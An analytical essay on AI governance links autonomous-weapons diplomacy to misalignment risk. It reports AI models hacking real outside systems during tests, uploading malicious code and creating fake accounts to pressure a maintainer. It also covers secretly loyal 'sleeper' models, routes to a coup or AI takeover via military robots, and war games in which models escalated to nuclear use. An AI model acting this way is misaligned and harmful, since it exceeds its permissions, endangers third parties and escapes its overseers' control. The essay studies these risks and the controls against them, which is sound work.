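Guterres wants to build cooperation through the UN's AI dialogue and its scientific panel, whose mandates exclude military uses. A framework developed from them would probably exclude autonomous weapons too, even though he mentions weapons in the same speeches.

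His earlier request for a treaty on autonomous weapons is easier to judge, because the treaty either exists by the given date or does not. A "framework" could be anything from a binding agreement to voluntary principles, so governments could announce one in November 2027 without accepting any obligation. The summit's own outcome had a similarly broad title, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, and in it participants urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. That may be a good idea, but it doesn't limit what any AI system or weapon may do.

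### What the appeals have produced

| Appeal | Supporters | Named prohibition | Negotiations | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Lines call, 2025 | Over 300 people and 90 organisations | Ten examples, none endorsed | None so far | Proposed an international inspection body |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Two governments | A principle on nuclear use, with no formal ban | None | None |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 | Two governments | None in the official accounts of the talks | A dialogue on AI | A channel for incidents, without inspections |
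| UN and ICRC on weapons, 2023 | The heads of both organisations | Bans on some autonomous weapons | Two more years of drafting in Geneva | None in force |
| Guterres on AI risks, 2026 | The Secretary-General | None for general AI | Too early to tell | Asked for independent oversight |

The weapons appeal has been followed by the most progress, but little of that progress can be credited to it. States had already been discussing autonomous weapons for ten years when Guterres and the ICRC set their deadline, and the expert group would probably have received more time anyway. The broader appeals started later, so the comparison is also unfair to them. Still, the Geneva talks have produced a definition and draft rules that governments can accept or reject, and none of the broader appeals has produced a comparable text.

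### The case for and against a longer list

An appeal that lists many risks can attract people who would not support a campaign about weapons alone. The Red Lines signatories include the head of Reporters Without Borders and the founder of a children's rights foundation, whose work gives them little reason to study autonomous weapons. Support from scientists in both China and the United States also makes it harder to dismiss the appeal as one country's attempt to hold back the other.

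There is also a substantive reason to state one principle for both risks, which is that the same model can be used in an office assistant and on an army's drone. A requirement that people be able to decide important matters and stop the software would apply to both uses, whereas AI laws with military exemptions don't cover the drone. A broad principle could draw lawmakers' attention to this gap, although they would still need detailed rules to fill it.

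The main danger is that agreement on the easiest item will be taken for agreement on the whole list. The campaigners describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". The United States and Russia oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, so by that standard governments could drop it, keep the ban on AI nuclear launches, and still announce that they had agreed on red lines for AI. Sullivan already did this to some extent when he presented the nuclear statement as progress on AI safety.

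An easy agreement can still be valuable, and nuclear command is a sensible place to start because a mistake there could kill so many people. But the 2024 statement has not led to a published rule on the software used to warn and advise leaders, or on non-nuclear weapons.

The campaigners' historical examples also favour narrower agreements. They cite treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, landmines and ozone-depleting substances, each of which covers one kind of weapon or a related group of chemicals. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention knew which weapons to look for, and they oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. Checking whether a model can copy itself requires computer specialists with access to the model, while checking whether a person approved a drone's target requires military records that armies want to keep secret.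 One inspection body could employ experts for both jobs, but it would need separate powers for each.

A single treaty would also make agreement on one risk depend on agreement on the other. A government willing to ban self-replicating models but unwilling to limit its drones would have to reject the whole treaty, unless it could choose which parts to join.

Separate appeals might also have failed in 2026. The request for a weapons treaty was precise and still failed, and Trump's objection to regulation applies to AI in general. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint text naming one decision that a person must always make, such as choosing each target in a city, would be better evidence of agreement than another promise of human control.

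## How armed machines and misaligned systems could make each other worse

Autonomous weapons and misalignment are different problems, but the strongest reason to consider them together is that each could make the other more dangerous. Robots that replace soldiers could let a misaligned system, or a few people, use force without anyone else's consent. AI models that advise commanders could push a crisis towards war, and competition over weapons could weaken safety research. Training machines to obey could prevent some disasters but make others easier to cause. Experiments provide some evidence about models' advice, while the argument that AI could enable coups rests mostly on reasoning about future technology. Some of the best-documented failures of 2026 happened on computer networks and involved no weapon.

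### Armed force without soldiers

The research organisation Forethought set out the argument about coups in a 2025 report. Even a dictator depends on other people, because soldiers, officials and workers can refuse to cooperate. If machines could do their jobs, a ruler would no longer need to win them over. Forethought was writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. It thought the likeliest plotters were heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and it described three ways AI could help them:

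- A head of state could insist that military robots put the leader's commands first, whatever the law says.
- The head of an AI company could secretly train models to serve one person while appearing to follow the law. If those models helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on until it reached military systems.
- A few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a coup, design new weapons or hack into machines the armed forces already own.

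A coup plotter would not need the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Forethought considers a takeover by a misaligned AI system very similar to one by a person, except that the system gives the orders. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how a system might reach that position. Even wars that do not involve great powers push armies to act quickly and on a large scale. Armies may respond by giving AI more secret information, more control over decisions and closer links to other equipment. A misaligned system could use the information to understand its situation and its control over decisions to pursue a hidden goal. But more access need not lead to a loss of human control, because armies can also require human approval and keep the power to override the system.

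The argument applies mainly to future robots that can do nearly everything a soldier does. A loitering munition could kill a minister, but it could not guard a government building, arrest anyone or hold a television station for a week, so plotters with today's drones would still need soldiers or police for most of a coup. The argument also depends on who controls the robots. If each unit's officers had to authorise their own robots, a plotter would still have to win over those officers.

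*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on political science research that explains coups by coordination within the armed forces. Units are more likely to comply if the plotters seem to be in control and others seem likely to support them. AI could help with this coordination, but coordination between AI systems would not by itself be a coup. The paper describes it as more plausible that leaders already in office would use AI to consolidate their power. They could do that with surveillance and loyal officials, so limits on weapons would offer little protection against it.

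Concentrated power also need not lead to catastrophe. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a convincing scenario has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. Forethought explains how two of them could fail, since robots could make soldiers' refusals and workers' strikes ineffective. Courts, elections and rival military services are also obstacles, though their strength varies between countries.

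One of the people behind the report suggested that preventing coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on the problem. A critic objected that, on this assumption, a coup might be a good thing. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future, while a human takeover would destroy 10% of it and end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. Anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover above 10% should then prefer the coup.

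That conclusion depends on the coup removing the danger from AI, which others doubted. Rival countries might continue to race. Plotters who rely on AI to seize power also cannot let many people supervise it, because most people would oppose the plan. They would have to trust the machines just when a misaligned system had most to gain from betraying them. If this is right, the two dangers increase together, and preventing coups also helps protect against AI takeover.

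There is little direct evidence. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it, so a secret loyalty is technically possible. They have not shown that a model with such a loyalty could get through military testing and then control a robot army. Some readers of the report worried that a leader who feared a coup might respond to its warning by putting allies in charge of the AI companies.

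### AI advice in a crisis

A general-purpose model could make a war worse just by giving bad advice. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this, a war game among eight fictional nations based loosely on real ones. In each game, the same language model ran all eight nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another model then summarised the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one of which began peacefully, and ran each combination ten times.

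The researchers scored each nation's actions to measure escalation. A de-escalating action counted −2, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear attack 60. A nation that postured twice and de-escalated once in a day would score 6. In the peaceful scenario, the average score for GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26 over the game. No model's score fell by a statistically significant amount in any scenario, though most of the rises were not statistically significant either. Some games escalated suddenly, and the researchers found no pattern they could use to predict when.

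Models with safety training rarely launched nuclear attacks. Such attacks made up about 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in the peaceful scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one in any scenario. A version of GPT-4 without this training used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions. Explaining one attack, it wrote, "We have it! Let's use it." All the models tended to build up their armed forces, even though they could have disarmed.

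Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept. They gave some nations conflicting goals and did not study enough games without such conflicts to know how much this mattered. They suggested that the models may have escalated because they learned from writing on international relations, which pays more attention to how countries escalate than to how they de-escalate, but they did not test this explanation.

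In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and a more detailed nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made them more severe, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

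At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or worse | Threat of a strategic strike or worse | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

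The last column covers three cases of all-out war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, while in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the accident rule turned into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Threats also usually failed, with opponents backing down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who had seen only the games without deadlines might have judged the model safe. But only certain scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other details in those scenarios.

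The rules of the game also favoured escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game, so refusing to make concessions was partly good strategy. Payne points out that the three models behaved very differently in the same situations, so the setting did not determine their behaviour. This helps explain the differences between models, but it does not show that they would all still be willing to use nuclear weapons under other rules. He also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

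Models appeared less aggressive in a larger test that had no winner. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists, 76 of them about escalation. It varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

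Part of the gap between these results comes from counting games rather than decisions. A model with an independent 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, roughly the average length in Payne's study. Payne found far higher rates, 64% to 86%, so the rules, the pressure of a continuing conflict or differences between the models must explain the rest of the gap.

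Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers were unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and in 24% of cases the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States, though some of this difference could reflect the countries' real nuclear policies.

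This instability is better evidence of a fault than the escalation is. A model that plays a ruthless leader may be following the game's instructions, and some governments do rely on nuclear threats. But no commander wants advice that changes when someone asks the same question again. An officer who asked only once might mistake one of several possible answers for the only one the model would give.

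None of these tests shows what would happen in a real headquarters. Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with no correct answers and had no human answers for comparison. They cite an earlier simulation of a US-China conflict in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but that simulation did not include nuclear options. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, which could change its behaviour. Models may also answer differently when a question looks like a test, the problem described in the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026).

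The most important missing evidence is how people would respond to the advice. They might reject a reckless recommendation, or come to rely on the model and approve its proposals with little thought, as Rivera and colleagues feared. Autonomous weapons would increase the danger in the second case, because they could carry out the plan before anyone reconsidered. The games also do not measure how much either technology raises the real chance of nuclear war, and Aguirre's calculation about soldiers' lives depends most on that number.

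### Competition, secrecy and safety research

Simmons-Edler and colleagues warned in 2024 that competition over autonomous weapons would harm civilian AI research. They argue that these weapons require AI experts, data and advanced chips, which governments that are ahead will try to keep from their rivals. These governments may restrict exports, review or censor publications, limit cooperation with foreigners and monitor researchers. China had already drawn major universities into weapons programmes as part of its policy of combining military and civilian research.

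Military secrecy would make misalignment harder to detect, because outsiders help find faults. A university researcher can look for signs of deception in a publicly available model, but not in one that an army keeps secret. The developers might find the same fault, but they would have fewer people looking for it and more reason to hurry. Some secrecy is still justified, for example to keep dangerous hacking methods from spreading.

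Simmons-Edler and colleagues proposed that governments regulate weapons research and military data while leaving basic AI research open. They also wanted universities and companies to declare how much military work they would accept. They thought restricting AI hardware and software would fail to stop autonomous weapons from spreading. The line between weapons research and basic AI research is hard to draw for general-purpose models, because better planning in an office assistant could also help it plan an attack.

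Later evidence supports the broader claim that rivalry weakens safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how politicians and companies use fear of losing to a rival to justify removing oversight. In 2025, for example, the US Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that without it the country would lose the AI race to China. The ban did not become law. Abiri argues that giving up safeguards for speed makes little sense because technical leads are short. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country might keep the advantage it gained for less than a year.

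But Abiri writes about AI competition in general, much of which is commercial. The Pentagon tried to exclude Anthropic after the company insisted on contractual limits. This is a more direct example of military demand working against a safety restriction, though the dispute was largely about who should decide.

Military demand can also support safety research. Armies want weapons that work, and the American memorandum of June 2026 made research on controlling AI a priority. Despite competition, developers and the British government published detailed accounts of serious failures in the autumn of 2026. It is reasonable to fear that secrecy will spread from weapons to safety research, but this is still mostly a prediction.

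### Obedience as a protection and a danger

More obedient AI seems easier to control, but it is also more useful to anyone who wants to do harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this trade-off for future AI that is better than people at virtually every intellectual task.

If such a system is misaligned, they argue, it may try to take power from people, because power is useful for almost any goal. If it is aligned, it will follow its controller's wishes, even malicious ones. A person or small group with the only such system could then dominate everyone else. This kind of misuse requires at least some alignment, because nobody could carry out a long, complicated plan with a system that kept pursuing its own goals.

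Critics doubt that misaligned AI would seek extreme power. One objection is that moderate power is usually enough, while trying to dominate humanity takes great effort and is risky. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a vastly superior system might need little effort, and that some goals, such as "maximise pleasure", have no natural stopping point. Another objection is that AI may follow a collection of habits learned in training rather than a single goal. They answer that a system able to do most human work would still have to plan, and that a good planner would notice how useful power is. These replies make the danger credible but don't establish how likely it is, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that stronger conclusions would need extensive empirical evidence.

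They argue that many current alignment techniques probably increase the risk of misuse, though some methods could in principle reduce misalignment without doing so. They therefore also recommend making systems robust, using controls that work even if a system is misaligned and, above all, good governance.

An armed robot shows the trade-off clearly. Suppose its commander might give it a lawful order to attack an enemy position or an order to fire on peaceful protesters.

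| Robot's behaviour | Lawful order | Order to fire on protesters |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | Attacks the intended target | Kills the protesters |
| Refuses orders it judges unlawful | Usually obeys, but may refuse by mistake | Refuses, if its judgement is sound |
| Pursues a wrongly learned goal | May attack something else | May obey or refuse for reasons nobody intended |

An obedient robot is the best aligned with its commander, but also the most useful for a coup. The ability to refuse orders, which Aguirre also considered, protects people only if the robot can recognise an unlawful order, and an enemy could try to trick it into refusing lawful ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI that controls dangerous weapons can be allowed to disobey as people sometimes do. If it can't, the paper argues, people must ask whether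 to build such systems at all.

Some people who discussed Forethought's report hoped that AI with good values would refuse to help with a coup. Others replied that developers might choose the wrong values, and that a system committed to them might resist correction. It may be safer to give armed robots a few firm prohibitions, such as never firing on civilians, and let authorised people correct everything else. But someone has to be able to change the prohibitions too, and anyone plotting a coup would try to get that power.

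### Break-ins without a weapon

The cyber incidents of 2026 show why misalignment also needs separate attention. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

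Human error was therefore part of the cause. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN in August and *The Indian Express* in September.

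A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave more worrying results. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards. It reported no resulting harm.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute then replayed the scenario to find out why this had happened. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked about such an attack separately, the model often answered that it would be harmful, so not knowing right from wrong does not fully explain the behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also mentioned more often that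 they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

None of these incidents involved a robot or a weapon that selects targets, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have applied. A rule requiring a person to approve each lethal attack would also have made no difference. The testers needed to isolate their systems properly, monitor the models and stop them quickly. The developers needed to find out why training had not prevented the behaviour.

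The incidents are somewhat relevant to armed machines because one of the routes to a coup that Forethought describes is hacking into military robots. They make that route easier to imagine but don't show that a model could take over a military network. Armies also don't yet have robots that could replace most of their soldiers, so there is less to seize than the scenario requires.

### Policies that address one risk or both

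Some measures protect against both a human plotter and a misaligned system, because each would need the same access to weapons. Others address only one of these dangers, or reduce one while increasing the other.

| Policy | Effect on misuse of armed machines | Effect on misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Several people must authorise a large deployment of armed robots | Stops one person acting alone | Helps if the AI cannot forge or manipulate the approvals |
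| A weapon lock and off switch that the AI cannot control | Helps if the plotters do not control them | Limits the damage from a system that ignores orders |
| Strong security for AI models and weapon networks | Makes theft and hacking harder | Makes it harder for a model to escape or seize weapons |
| Independent tests for hidden goals | Could reveal a secret loyalty | Could reveal a wrongly learned goal |
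| A ban on weapons that target people | Removes weapons that are easy to abuse | Removes one means of violence, but leaves the faulty goal |
| Isolating models during cyber tests | Little effect | Prevents some accidental attacks |
| Training a model to follow its user more closely | Can make misuse easier | Reduces some kinds of misalignment |

The first two policies do not depend on knowing why a machine is about to attack. If a robot unit cannot leave its base without approval from two officers in separate chains of command, the rule obstructs an ambitious general as well as a faulty model. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* compares such arrangements to the way some rulers divide their armed forces to make a coup harder. It warns that dividing control over AI helps only if no single group can disable every means of recovery. Two officers who use the same compromised AI system to check an order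 would provide much less protection than they appear to.

Tests for hidden goals can serve both purposes, but they are irrelevant to a simple munition that matches radar signals, because it has no goals to hide. Limits on that weapon's targets, area and duration are more useful. Models that advise commanders need another kind of test, in which evaluators repeat the same questions while varying the deadline, country and wording. These tests could reveal unstable or reckless advice before an army relies on it, but they would not make an autonomous weapon better at distinguishing a soldier from a civilian.
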